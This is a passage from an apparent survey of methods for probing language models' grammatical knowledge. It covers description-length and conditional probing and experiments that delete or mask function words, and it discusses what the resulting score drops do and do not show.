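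|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.7% | 94% | 80% | 63% | 26% |
| Type of dependency link | 38.0% | 76% | 69% | 46% | 33% |
| Are these two words linked? | 42.4% | 70% | 67% | 66% | 63% |

Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that probes on random encoders rely on memorised words much more than probes on trained models do, and that ordinary probes can distinguish the two kinds of encoder once the repeated items are removed. The first claim is well supported for part-of-speech tagging. But the first two rows show a wide gap between the two even on the full test sets, before any items were removed. Their random encoders were weaker than those in the earlier studies of ELMo, which kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above. In a fully untrained BERT, the vectors for "onion" and "carrot" are unrelated, so learning to label one word does not help a probe label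 the other.

The share of repeated items, 97.1% for the Penn Treebank, is also puzzling. If that many words had only one tag in training, guessing each word's most common tag should be right about 97% of the time, yet Zhang and Bowman got 89.9% on the same newspaper text. The filter may have removed every item whose word and tag had occurred together in training, even if the word also had other tags. That would leave only items for which memorised tags are missing or wrong, so the filter itself would partly cause the random encoders' low scores.

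The filter targets memorised words, so it does not remove cues from position or neighbouring words. Even if "saffron" never occurs in the training data, a probe can label it a noun because "the" comes before it. Trained BERT's 80% on the remaining items could come from such cues, from grammar, or from the similarity between words like "saffron" and words in the training data.

The exception in the third row is the most relevant to surface cues. Whether two words are linked depends heavily on how close they are, and on this task the trained and untrained networks scored within four points of each other. The gap was somewhat wider with a probe that had a hidden layer (79% and 73%). The Penn Treebank version of the task showed the same pattern, with 64% and 63% for the linear probe and 87% and 80% for the probe with a hidden layer.

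### Counting the bits

Accuracy ignores how much effort a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed to measure the effort as well, using the same description length that Lovering and colleagues later used to compare cues with grammatical rules. The sender transmits the labels in blocks of growing size, the first without any help from a probe. After each block, both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. The total number of bits is

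L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. A probe that learns the task from a few examples gives a short code. One that has to memorise thousands of words gives a long code, even if it ends up just as accurate.

Voita and Titov applied this to the part-of-speech task and its control version, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

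| ELMo vectors | Accuracy: real labels | Accuracy: random labels | Thousands of bits: real | Thousands of bits: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before context is added | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Without a probe, the roughly 950,000 labels would take about 5.2 million bits to encode. In the first row, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, because a random label depends only on the word, while a real one can depend on the sentence. The code for the random labels was still much longer than the code for the real ones. Accuracy also changed with the probe's size and random starting weights, but the code lengths were stable.

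Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a random encoder that kept ELMo's trained word vectors. Encoding the types of dependency links took 175,000 bits without context, 106,000 with the random encoder's first layer, and 74,000 with ELMo's. The random encoder, which had learned nothing about combining words, therefore achieved about two thirds of the saving from context. For parts of speech, it achieved 62%. Voita and Titov prefer to compare compression ratios, and by that measure the random encoder achieves less than half of the gain.

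Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that code length is inherently the better measure. They argue that for a simple probe and a large dataset, the length of the code describing the probe depends on the number of weights and examples, which are the same for a trained and a random encoder. The argument fits linear probes best. In Voita and Titov's experiment with 1,000-unit layers, the code describing the probe was several times longer for random labels than for real ones.

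Researchers still use description-length probes, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an implementation. However, these probes have a weakness as a defence against surface cues, because a short code means that the labels are easy to learn from the vectors, and surface cues are often easier to learn than grammar. For example, the rule "a word after 'the' is a noun" would give a very short code if the vectors stored the previous word clearly.

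Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiments with little training data support this. They trained probes to identify the type of a dependency link, using either BERT's sixth layer or its layer 0, whose vectors contain no context. With up to 1,024 examples, layer 0 gave better results. An informal look at the answers suggested that the layer 0 probes were quicker to learn the simplest links, such as the one between a noun and its article, perhaps because a word like "the" is easiest to recognise before the model mixes in its context. So a probe may well learn cues from function words first.

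Kunz and Kuhlmann also found that results with few training examples depend on the length of the vector. ELMo's word vectors are half as long as those of its LSTM layers, and they did worse than the first LSTM layer at every training size. When Kunz and Kuhlmann repeated each word vector to double its length, which adds no information, the word vectors did better than that layer with up to about 2,000 examples.

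### What a vector adds to the word itself

Researchers usually account for a baseline by subtracting its score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing* that this can be badly misleading. Suppose that 90 of 100 words have their usual part of speech and ten have an unusual one, like "man" in "The old man the boats". A probe on the word alone gets the 90 right. Suppose also that a vector reveals the part of speech of only the ten unusual words. Ignoring lucky guesses, a probe on this vector gets ten right, so subtraction gives 10 − 90 = −80. This score makes the vector look worthless, although it contains exactly the information that the word alone lacks.

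Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. If *B* is the baseline vector and *h* is the model's vector, the information gained is

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

where [B; h] is the two lists of numbers joined end to end, 0 is a list of zeros that fills the empty place, and Perf is the probe's performance. In the example, the first probe gets all 100 words right and the second gets 90, so the gain is 10.

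Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits. Let H(Y | B) be the lowest average value of −log₂ p(correct label) that a probe of the chosen type can reach when it has only *B*. Then the gain is

H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h).

The choice of probe is part of the definition. In principle, a powerful enough probe could recover any property from the sentence itself, just as someone with unlimited computing time could decrypt an encrypted document. The model makes the property easier to find, but how easy depends on the type of probe, such as the linear probes Hewitt and colleagues used.

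Using the word's context-free vector as *B* changed the comparison between layers. For coarse parts of speech in ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first LSTM layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Most of the information the second layer had lost was already available from the word itself. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part that the word alone did not provide lasted into much deeper layers.

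For the types of dependency links, ELMo's first layer added a substantial 1.00 bits beyond what the word itself provided. Neighbouring words could account for some or all of this gain, because *B* contained only the word itself. If *B* also included the context-free vectors of the words on either side, the gain would measure what *h* adds to the word and its immediate neighbours. With a linear probe, the gain would still include any information that *h* makes usable by combining the neighbours in ways the probe cannot, so the test would also need a more flexible probe as a check.

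### Predicting the vector from the grammar

In May 2026, *Beyond Decodability* took the opposite direction. Its encoding probe predicts the model's vector from a list of known properties, such as the word's meaning and part of speech. If the prediction gets worse without a property, that property contributed something that the others could not replace. The measure is the unexplained variance,

UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total variation in the vectors) = 1 − R²

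and the contribution of syntax, for example, is

UV(all properties except syntax) − UV(all properties).

The encoding probe already takes the word as an input, so the measured contribution of syntax includes only what the word does not explain. The method also puts the contributions of different properties on one scale, so they can be compared directly, unlike accuracies on different tasks.

The study applied the method to BERT and several speech models, using transcribed audiobooks. It represented each word by a context-free vector of 100 numbers. In every layer of BERT, leaving out either the words or the syntax made the prediction worse, and leaving out the words had the larger effect. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a 2024 update of BERT's design, gave similar results. The study concludes that these models encode syntactic information beyond what the words alone explain.

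The comparison between words and syntax is less reliable, because a property described by more numbers can explain more variation. In one of the speech models, cutting the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of its original size.

The main difficulty with surface cues is that the study counts some of them as syntax. Its syntactic features include the word's position and the sentence's length, along with part of speech, the type of dependency link and two measures of tree depth. BERT's vectors contain position from the start, so position alone would probably make "syntax" contribute something. The study also leaves neighbouring words out of the inputs. If BERT's vector for "onion" records that "the" came before it, the label "noun" can help predict that part of the vector, and the study would count this as a contribution from syntax. The same method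 could test both possibilities if position and neighbouring words were each given a separate group.

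## What happens to scores when function words are removed?

Researchers can also remove function words from the sentences and measure the score again. On grammar tests, the score usually falls. The size of the drop depends on what replaces the words and on whether the model was trained on text altered in the same way.

### Altering one sentence

Besides its identity and position, which both give clues to the phrases of a sentence, a function word takes up a place, which affects the length of the sentence and the distances between the other words. Each alteration removes a different part of this information:

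| Alteration | Result | Identity | Position | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | the chef with the knives is chopping an onion | kept | kept | 9 words |
| Delete | chef knives chopping onion | lost | lost | 4 words |
| Mask | ▢ chef ▢ ▢ knives ▢ chopping ▢ onion | lost | kept | 9 places |
| Shuffle identities | until chef an of knives by chopping was onion | lost | kept | 9 words |
| Collapse each class to one word | the chef at the knives will chopping the onion | class only | kept | 9 words |
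| Move | the chef the with knives is chopping an onion | kept | partly lost | 9 words |

Deleting function words changes the most at once. It moves "chef" and "chopping" from five places apart to two, and it removes "is", the only word that shows the verb's number. It can also change the meaning. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax* (2023) points out that without "and" and "or", a model cannot distinguish "A and B" from "A or B".

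Researchers mask a function word either by replacing it with a neutral symbol or by leaving it in place and stopping the other words from attending to it. Shuffling also destroys the word's identity and keeps its position, but it adds false cues. In the table, for example, "by chopping" looks like the start of a phrase about method, which the original sentence doesn't have.

### Testing a finished model or training a new one

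Researchers can make any of these alterations at test time only or before training. In test-time ablation, a model trained on ordinary text is tested on altered sentences. It may score badly because it relies on the missing words or because its training data contained no text like this. Retraining avoids the second problem by training a new model on altered text from the start. But the new model may learn to use other cues, so its score shows what a model can learn without function words rather than how the original model uses them.

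O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, compared the two approaches. They trained models of GPT-2's design on 103 million words of Wikipedia. The models predicted words from a stretch of intact text, and before that stretch came 512 tokens of earlier text, which the researchers altered in various ways. They measured how much of the benefit of the earlier text each alteration destroyed:

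share lost = (L(altered) − L(intact)) / (L(none) − L(intact))

L is the average of −log p(next word), so a lower value means better predictions. With invented numbers, if L is 3.000 without earlier text, 2.900 with intact earlier text and 2.913 with altered earlier text, the share lost is 0.013 / 0.100, or 13%.

That was the actual result for models trained on earlier text with only its nouns and verbs, measured over the first 256 tokens after the altered part. Keeping only the nouns led to a 20% loss, and keeping only the function words led to a considerably larger one. For words 256 to 512 tokens after the altered part, the model with only content words predicted slightly better than the model with the full text. Deleting words cannot add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text left the model less to memorise from its training data.

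They then made the same deletions at test time, in a model trained on intact text, and its predictions got much worse. A large test-time drop can therefore occur even when the remaining words contain most of the information a model could have used.

These figures are weak evidence about grammar within a sentence. Most of the predicted words had plenty of intact text right before them, including function words, and O'Connor and Andreas state that they did not test sentence-internal grammar. The benefit of the extra context was also small, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, by about 4%.

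### Training GPT-2 on altered Wikipedia text

Yang and colleagues applied the retraining approach to grammar. They listed 116 English function words (determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliaries) and altered them in a 76-million-word training set from Wikipedia. They left pronouns alone because removing "she" or "him" would take away a subject or an object, not just a grammatical marker. They then trained GPT-2 Small from scratch three times on each version of the text, with a different random starting point each time.

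Yang and colleagues tested the models on BLiMP, the collection of English minimal pairs, altered in the same way as the training text. With function words deleted, for example, "Brian thought that Rebecca was criticizing him" became "Brian thought Rebecca criticizing him", and the model had to prefer it to the version ending in "himself". They dropped 13 of the 67 sets, including every test of agreement between determiners and nouns, because the function word itself decides the answer there. They also dropped, for all models, any pair whose two sentences became identical under one of the alterations, so that every model faced the same underlying pairs.

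Besides the alterations in the table above, they tried two others. One replaced each function word with one of ten invented words, such as "thi" or "wist", which made every form rarer. The other chose each function word based on the next word in the sentence, regardless of the phrase.

For comparison, they trained a 5-gram model on each version. This model predicts a word by counting which words followed the previous four in the training text, so it cannot represent a tree.

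| Function words in the training and test text | GPT-2 Small | 5-gram model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 72.7% | 55.5% |
| Each class collapsed to one word | 70.9% | 55.4% |
| Each word split into ten invented words | 69.7% | 52.8% |
| Moved next to the word they depend on | 69.7% | 54.5% |
| Determined by the next word | 67.4% | 56.1% |
| Identities shuffled | 67.0% | 53.4% |
| Deleted | 60.7% | 54.1% |

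GPT-2 scored 22.7 points above the 50% expected from guessing on natural text, and deleting function words lowered its score by 12.0 points. The 5-gram model scored only 5.5 points above chance on natural text and barely changed after deletion. Sequences of up to five words therefore explain little of GPT-2's score on these pairs, although longer-range surface cues could still explain it.

The models with shuffled function words scored 6.3 points higher than those with none. A random function word still marks a place where some function word belongs, even though the word itself is uninformative, so about half of the 12 points may come from position and spacing alone. Replacing all the words in each class with a single word recovered 10.2 of the 12 points. For most of these tests, knowing where a determiner or preposition appeared was apparently enough, without knowing which one it was.

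Yang and colleagues conclude that function words help most when they are frequent but still varied. The evidence for variety is weaker, because the 1.8-point drop in accuracy with only five function words fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). All the other alterations lowered accuracy significantly.

The averages combine very different results:

| Area of grammar | Natural | Collapsed | Shuffled | Deleted |
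|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular verb forms | 89.7% | 89.7% | 84.6% | 59.1% |
| Links between a word like "what" and a gap later in the sentence | 65.9% | 72.5% | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| Argument structure (which subjects and objects a verb allows) | 74.2% | 68.8% | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 68.5% | 58.9% | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| What pronouns and words like "himself" can refer to | 73.9% | 72.7% | 67.7% | 64.2% |
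| Agreement of "himself", "herself" and "themselves" | 94.8% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 94.8% |

Scores in the last row hardly change, presumably because a content word usually determines the answer. For example, "Maria praised herself" is preferable to "Maria praised himself" with or without function words nearby.

The first row shows the largest drop, but much of it probably isn't caused by losing a cue. These pairs contrast forms like "the chef broke the plate" and "the chef broken the plate". Removing function words, including auxiliaries, turns "the chef has broken the plate" into "chef broken plate", so the altered training text contains both forms as ordinary sentences. Even a model that learned this text perfectly would have less basis for preferring "broke".

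Scores on subject-verb agreement fell almost as much when function words were collapsed as when they were deleted. Pairs like "this" and "these" or "is" and "are" differ only in number, and collapsing erases that difference. Moving the function words, which leaves their forms intact, lowered the agreement score by only 1.4 points.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model had learned its own version of English by having it choose that version of a sentence from seven. Most models chose correctly more than 96% of the time. The model with shuffled identities was correct 16% of the time, close to the 14% expected from guessing, and the one with invented words was correct 6% of the time. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that these two versions are much harder to learn. However, random or very varied words may be inherently improbable, so that even a model that had learned such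 text well would give a higher probability to versions with predictable function words.

### Removing function words from a finished model

If the models depend on function words, they should do worse when those words are missing at test time. Yang and colleagues tried both deleting and masking the function words in tests of models they had trained with them. To mask a function word, they blocked attention to and from it, which left a placeholder without content.

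Removing function words lowered accuracy significantly in every model, and most in the one trained on natural English. Accuracy fell least in models whose training text had random function words, or function words determined by the next word. This fits the training results, since learning what the function words signal would have helped those models little.

Deleting function words generally lowered scores more than masking them. Yang and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the position of function words helps even when their identity is hidden. But deletion also shortens the sentence and puts words side by side that the model has rarely seen together, so the difference could partly reflect unfamiliar input. The retrained models also did better with uninformative function words than with none, and they are better evidence for the role of position because each was trained on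 text like its test sentences.

The model trained on invented function words had the largest average drop when function words were masked, but the drop was not statistically significant, so the three runs must have differed a great deal. Masking may also disrupt more than the model's use of function words. GPT-2 predicts each word from the vector at the previous position, so if that position holds a masked function word, the model may have to predict the next word with almost no information.

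Yang and colleagues also examined GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, the attention operations that run in parallel within each layer. For each area of BLiMP, they identified the head that most often linked words to function words. In the model trained on natural English, a few heads in the third and fourth layers did this for most areas, while the other models usually spread this work over more heads. The spread, measured as entropy, averaged 2.74 bits for natural text and 4.02 bits for text with displaced function words.

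They describe the natural pattern as stable, but their three runs gave 2.47, 2.05 and 3.71 bits. In the third run, three of the models trained on altered text had more concentrated attention than the model trained on natural text. Three runs are too few to establish that natural function words reliably produce specialised heads.

### Hiding one word: the French "que"

Removing all function words at once cannot show which of them matters for a given test. In their 2023 study of French agreement, Li and colleagues also hid a single word, *que*. This word passes on the noun's number in participle agreement ("les offres que le directeur a acceptées") but plays no part in subject-verb agreement ("les chats que Noûr aime bien jouent").

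Li and colleagues set the attention weight of *que* to zero only when the model predicted the verb form. This kept the prediction from taking information directly from *que*, but the words in between had already attended to it and could still pass on some of its information. A probe predicted the participle's number from the words between the noun and the participle with 92.3% accuracy on average. The intervention therefore measures only the direct contribution of *que*.

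Their worked example is "Les cadeaux que le directeur a acceptés" ("The gifts that the director has accepted"). The numbers are the logarithms of the probabilities for the two forms of the participle, so values closer to zero mean higher probabilities:

| | *acceptés* (plural, correct) | *accepté* (singular, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| *que* visible | −5.9 | −8.3 |
| *que* hidden | −13.7 | −11.9 |

When *que* is visible, the plural's log-probability is 2.4 higher than the singular's. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, this makes the plural e^2.4, or about 11, times as likely. When *que* is hidden, the singular's log-probability is 1.8 higher, making it about six times as likely as the plural. The probabilities of earlier words don't change, because the intervention affects only the last step.

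Hiding *que* also makes both forms much less likely, the plural by a factor of about 2,400 and the singular by a factor of about 37. It therefore disrupts the prediction of this participle in general, especially the plural. An agreement score measures only which of the two forms is more likely, so it doesn't capture the general disruption.

Over all the sentences, the effect depended strongly on the construction:

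| Words hidden when the model predicts the verb form | Participle agreement | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 98.9% |
| *que* | 78.8% | 96.7% |
| The noun, with its articles and adjectives | 71.4% | 89.1% |
| Both of these | 66.9% | 86.0% |
| All the other words between the noun and the verb form | 87.1% | 82.0% |

For participles, hiding the single word *que* lowered scores more than hiding all the other words in between, including the auxiliary, so the drop is unlikely to come merely from missing words. For subject-verb agreement, hiding *que* had little effect, while hiding the other words in the relative clause lowered scores even more than hiding the subject itself. Li and colleagues suggest that the model uses those words to tell where the clause ends, but they did not test this.

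The effect is also much larger on difficult sentences. As before, difficulty depends on how many of the five word-position rules give the right answer:

| Rules that work | Participle: *que* visible | Participle: *que* hidden | Subject-verb: *que* visible | Subject-verb: *que* hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 95.9% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 63.9% | 98.4% | 93.4% |
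| 2 | 87.4% | 49.4% | 97.7% | 91.5% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 32.1% | 96.8% | 94.1% |
| 0 | 73.8% | 30.8% | 94.1% | 89.3% |

(The scores with *que* visible differ slightly from the main results of the same study.)

Accuracy fell by only 3.4 points on the easiest participles, so testing only those sentences would have made *que* look unimportant. On participles where only one rule works, accuracy fell by 44.8 points, to well below chance. Li and colleagues note that plural participles, which dominate the harder groups, account for most of the below-chance results. Without *que*, the model seems to have defaulted to the singular or relied on singular words near the participle.

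The small drop for subject-verb agreement also suggests that the model doesn't apply the rule "agree with the noun before *que*" by looking directly for *que* when choosing the main verb. If it did, removing *que* should have lowered its score by more than about two points.

An earlier experiment gave a similar result for participles. In *How Distributed are Distributed Representations?*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022) hid *que* in the same way from the transformer used in their 2021 study, and accuracy fell from 93.6% to 79.0%. They grouped the sentences by number of attractors instead of by rules. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 82.9% for sentences with no attractor, from 82.8% to 53.3% for those with one, and from 71.4% to 36.4% for those with two.

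In the 2022 study, hiding the noun lowered accuracy to 84.0%. In 2023, the researchers also hid the noun's articles and adjectives, and accuracy fell to 71.4%. French articles show number (*le* and *les*), so the earlier model could probably still detect the plural from *les* when *cadeaux* was hidden. The two models were not identical, but they were about equally accurate before the intervention.

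### Newer models

The few function-word ablations on newer models mostly measure general knowledge or word prediction instead of grammar. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted either common function words or only articles from two benchmarks at test time. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong hides simple facts in long stretches of unrelated text.

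| Model | MMLU: original | No function words | No articles | BABILong: original | No function words | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2% | 33.2% | 35.6% | 36.6% | 32.6% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 34.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 33.4% | 38.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 35.9% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.0% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 38.8% | 33.1% | 38.9% |

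MMLU scores dropped by 3.0 to 6.5 points, which is a larger loss than it looks because guessing among four answers already gives 25%. Llama 3 8B lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Removing only the articles made little difference, and it made none for Llama 3 8B on BABILong.

In another version, Razzhigaev and colleagues had GPT-4o delete only the function words and punctuation marks that it judged unnecessary for the meaning. MMLU scores still fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points. They infer that models store information about the context at these words. But the models had trained on ordinary text, so the unfamiliar style could also have lowered the scores. They did not report scores after deleting the same number of content words, which would have helped to show whether the effect is specific to function words.

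Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, picked a content word for the model to predict and used line breaks to replace all the articles, prepositions or punctuation marks within a certain distance before it. As a control, they replaced an equal number of random content words. They repeated this at about 20 distances, from 5 to 105 tokens, and counted how often replacing the function words did more damage than the control did.

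| Model | Articles | Prepositions | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35% | 35% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 0% | 5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 10% | 76% | 0% |

Replacing function words lowered the average probability of the target word in all three models, but usually by no more than replacing content words did. The exception was prepositions in OPT-1.3B. With a window of 50 tokens, the model's average probability for the target fell by 0.094 when prepositions were replaced and by 0.063 in the control condition. With a window of five tokens, the probability fell more in the control condition.

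These results are unstable. Dangal and Shakya report that the average effect could differ by a factor of two between runs with identical settings, and none of the Llama results remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also acknowledge that a line break often marks the end of a paragraph, so it is not neutral. Because they measured the probability of one word without comparing it with that of an ungrammatical alternative, the drops may have nothing to do with grammar.

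Nobody seems to have published results for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 on minimal pairs or agreement tests with the function words removed. The evidence on grammar comes from small models (fewer than 130 million parameters) that the researchers trained themselves.

### Trained probes

Ablations of probes are even rarer. Despite the many probing studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, experiments that delete or mask function words in a trained probe's test sentences appear to be almost nonexistent.

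The closest study removes and reorders words other than function words. Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, trained a linear probe to recognise expressions like "day to day" and reject lookalikes such as "sticking plastic to plastic". The probe used only BERT's vector for "to". Its accuracy was above 90% from the fifth layer, compared with about 68% for a classifier that used only context-free vectors of the nouns.

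Scivetti and Schneider then altered the test sentences without retraining the probe. They changed "room to room" to "to room room", "room room to", "to room" or "room to", so the correct output was always "no". In the first three layers, the probe still often output "yes", probably because it relied more on the words than on their arrangement. In the later layers, it output "no" for most of the altered versions, and it was most accurate at layer 9. A high score on ordinary sentences would not have revealed this difference between layers.

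*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) removes information from the vectors instead of words from the sentence. It reports that removing the average vector for a sentence structure made it much harder for a linear classifier to identify the sentence's sequence of word categories, while removing the average for a randomly chosen structure had little effect. This is good evidence that the classifier depended on structural information in the vectors, but that information could include cues from function words, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect.

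Deleting function words would also be awkward for many probes. Scivetti and Schneider's probe reads the vector for "to", so it would have nothing left to read. A tree probe would face a different tree. "The chef with the knives chops the onion" has seven links, and four of them involve a function word. After deletion, "chef knives chops onion" has three:

```
chops
├── chef
│   └── knives
└── onion
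```

Linking each word to the next gets 43% of the links right in the original sentence but 67% (two of three) in the shortened one. Deleting function words can therefore make a tree probe look better by making the sentence easier for this rule. Masking them avoids this because every word keeps its place, and researchers could score the probe before and after masking on the same three links between content words.

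## Does a lower score without function words prove a shortcut?

A lower score without function words does not prove that a model or probe uses a shortcut, because removing the words takes away information that a shortcut and a correct analysis may both need. A shortcut fails where the surface cues and the grammar disagree, and removing words doesn't create such a disagreement.

### A correct analysis also needs function words

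A French speaker has to notice *que* to choose between *accepté* and *acceptés* in "les cadeaux que le directeur a acceptés", because *que* links the participle to the plural noun *cadeaux*. A model that handled the grammar properly should therefore do worse when *que* is hidden, as the French transformers did.

Li and colleagues (2022) interpret the drop in this way, and a second result supports their interpretation. They hid everything between the noun and the participle except *que* and the word right before the participle, usually the auxiliary. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 85.3%, a smaller drop than when they hid only *que*. On sentences with two attractors, it fell only from 71.4% to 68.3%. They infer that the model relies mainly on the same words as people do.

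A lower score without function words is good evidence about which words the model uses, but not about the rule it applies to them. The rule "agree with the noun before *que*" uses the same words as an analysis of the clause, but it picks the wrong noun in "les propositions de la fédération qu'il a faites". If *qu'* is hidden, a model that follows this rule and a model that analyses the clause both lose a word they rely on, so only their answers to the intact sentence can distinguish them.

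### Text unlike anything in training

"Chef knives chops onion" isn't normal English, and BERT has seen few sentences like it. Such out-of-distribution input can lower a score even when the missing words contained little useful information.

The best-known demonstration uses images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each photo's pixels with a constant color. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% on ordinary photos to 0.5% on the altered ones. A new classifier trained on photos altered the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information must still have been there.

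They also built an artificial dataset in which each example had 16 numbers, only four of them related to the answer. Removing the other 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of a model that was already trained, but models retrained without them lost no accuracy until some of the four informative numbers were removed too. All 16 numbers shared a source of noise, so the original model had probably learned to use the 12 to cancel the noise in the four. A probe could likewise depend on a word that has no information about the label by itself.

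In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) partly disagree with this argument. They write that for one finished model, the changed input clearly caused the drop, because nothing else changed. Asking how the model would have done if such input were familiar is asking about a different model. They worry instead that a model's response to unfamiliar input depends heavily on its random starting weights and training settings. For example, if a model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative and a researcher then replaces the word with a mask symbol, the model's output reveals little about what it learned, because that symbol was not in the training data for the task.

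Both arguments seem right, and they concern different claims. A drop in score at test time shows that the probe's output depends on the function words, but not that the probe learned to get the label from them, whether by grammar or by a shortcut.

Hase and colleagues address this by including altered text in training. They gave BERT each training example twice, once intact and once with 50% to 95% of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on intact text by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on altered text by up to 22.9 points. Researchers can then test the same model on both kinds of text.

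Retraining a probe in this way could help it adapt to the unusual vectors, but BERT would still be processing text unlike its training data, and the probe cannot recover information that BERT failed to compute. Training the language model on altered text as well, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the probe then tests a different model from the original.

### Shifted positions

Deleting function words also moves the remaining words closer to the start of the sentence. "Onion" is the eighth word of "The chef with the knives chops the onion" but the fourth word of "chef knives chops onion". A probe that had learned "nouns near the start are subjects" might now label "onion" a subject. The score would then fall because of a shortcut based on word position, not function words.

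O'Connor and Andreas reduced this problem by adding a blank token at the start of the text for each token they deleted, so the intact text after the altered stretch kept its place. This works less well within a single sentence. With four blanks in front, "onion" would still be eighth, but "chef" would move from second to fifth. Masking the function words instead of deleting them keeps every other word in its original position.

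Hase and colleagues found that the difference between deletion and masking, which Yang and colleagues treated as the effect of position, can come from unfamiliar input. They removed the same random words in five ways from the input of BERT and RoBERTa models that were already trained. The models usually did best when a mask symbol replaced the words or when the other words could not attend to them. On movie-review sentences, deletion lowered RoBERTa's score by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. When they trained BERT on altered examples of an inference task, the differences between the methods almost disappeared. Position probably matters more for grammar than for these tasks, but a grammar study would need the same kind of training to show this.

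### Ambiguity and lost meaning

Removing function words sometimes changes the correct answer. "The chef cooks for the waiter" becomes "chef cooks waiter", where "waiter" looks like the object of "cooks" rather than part of a prepositional phrase. A probe that labels it an object is marked wrong for giving the natural reading. Researchers could avoid this by having people label the shortened sentences and keeping only those that still get the original answer.

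Function words also contribute to meaning. Pasquiou and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax*, trained models on novels reduced to their content words, to compare the models with brain scans of people listening to a story. They acknowledge that removing "and" and "or" can change the logic of a sentence.

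That problem can affect agreement tests. English has "The waiter and the chef sing" but "The waiter or the chef sings". Without function words, both subjects become "waiter chef", and even someone with perfect knowledge of English grammar could not tell which verb form is correct.

Removing function words doesn't remove all the grammar either. Pasquiou and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the syntactic category of words from their models' vectors. With models trained on intact text, the classifiers were right about 75% of the time. With models trained only on content words, they were still right 45% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing, possibly because content words still show properties such as whether they are singular or plural. The size of a drop therefore doesn't measure how much a score depends on grammar as a whole.

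### Why an unchanged score does not prove grammar

The rule "nouns before the verb are subjects" gives the same labels for "The chef chops the onion" and "chef chops onion". A probe that used only this rule would be using a shortcut, but it could keep its full score after the function words were deleted.

Word meaning can also supply the answer. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) showed English and Russian speakers a verb, its subject and its object from real sentences, with the nouns in random order and without grammatical endings, and asked which noun did the action. People chose correctly about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian. A neural network did a similar task in 30 languages with a median accuracy of 87%, although the words in that task kept any case endings.

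A model without any information about word order or function words might therefore still get almost nine out of ten such clauses right. Mahowald and colleagues point out that average scores can stay high even if a model fails on the sentences that can't be interpreted without grammar, such as "The waiter thanked the chef". Their figures apply only to picking the doer in clauses with two full nouns. Working out the structure of a long sentence from its content words would be much harder.

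Redundancy can hide a dependence in other ways too. Hooker and colleagues warn that if several inputs contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, so they test several levels of removal. Li and colleagues found similar redundancy inside a transformer's vectors. A probe predicted the participle's number with 90.1% accuracy from 90 entries of the vectors, but a probe trained without those entries still reached 93.8%.

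### Deleting as many content words

Deleting any words disrupts a sentence, so researchers need to compare the effect of deleting function words with that of deleting other words. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, using an LSTM trained on newspaper text. They deleted words more than five places before the word the model had to predict. Removing all the function words there made its predictions about 15% worse, but removing the same number of random words did about as much damage. Removing the content words raised perplexity by about 65%, compared with 17% for an equal number of random words. Without these controls, the 15% could look like an effect specific to function words.

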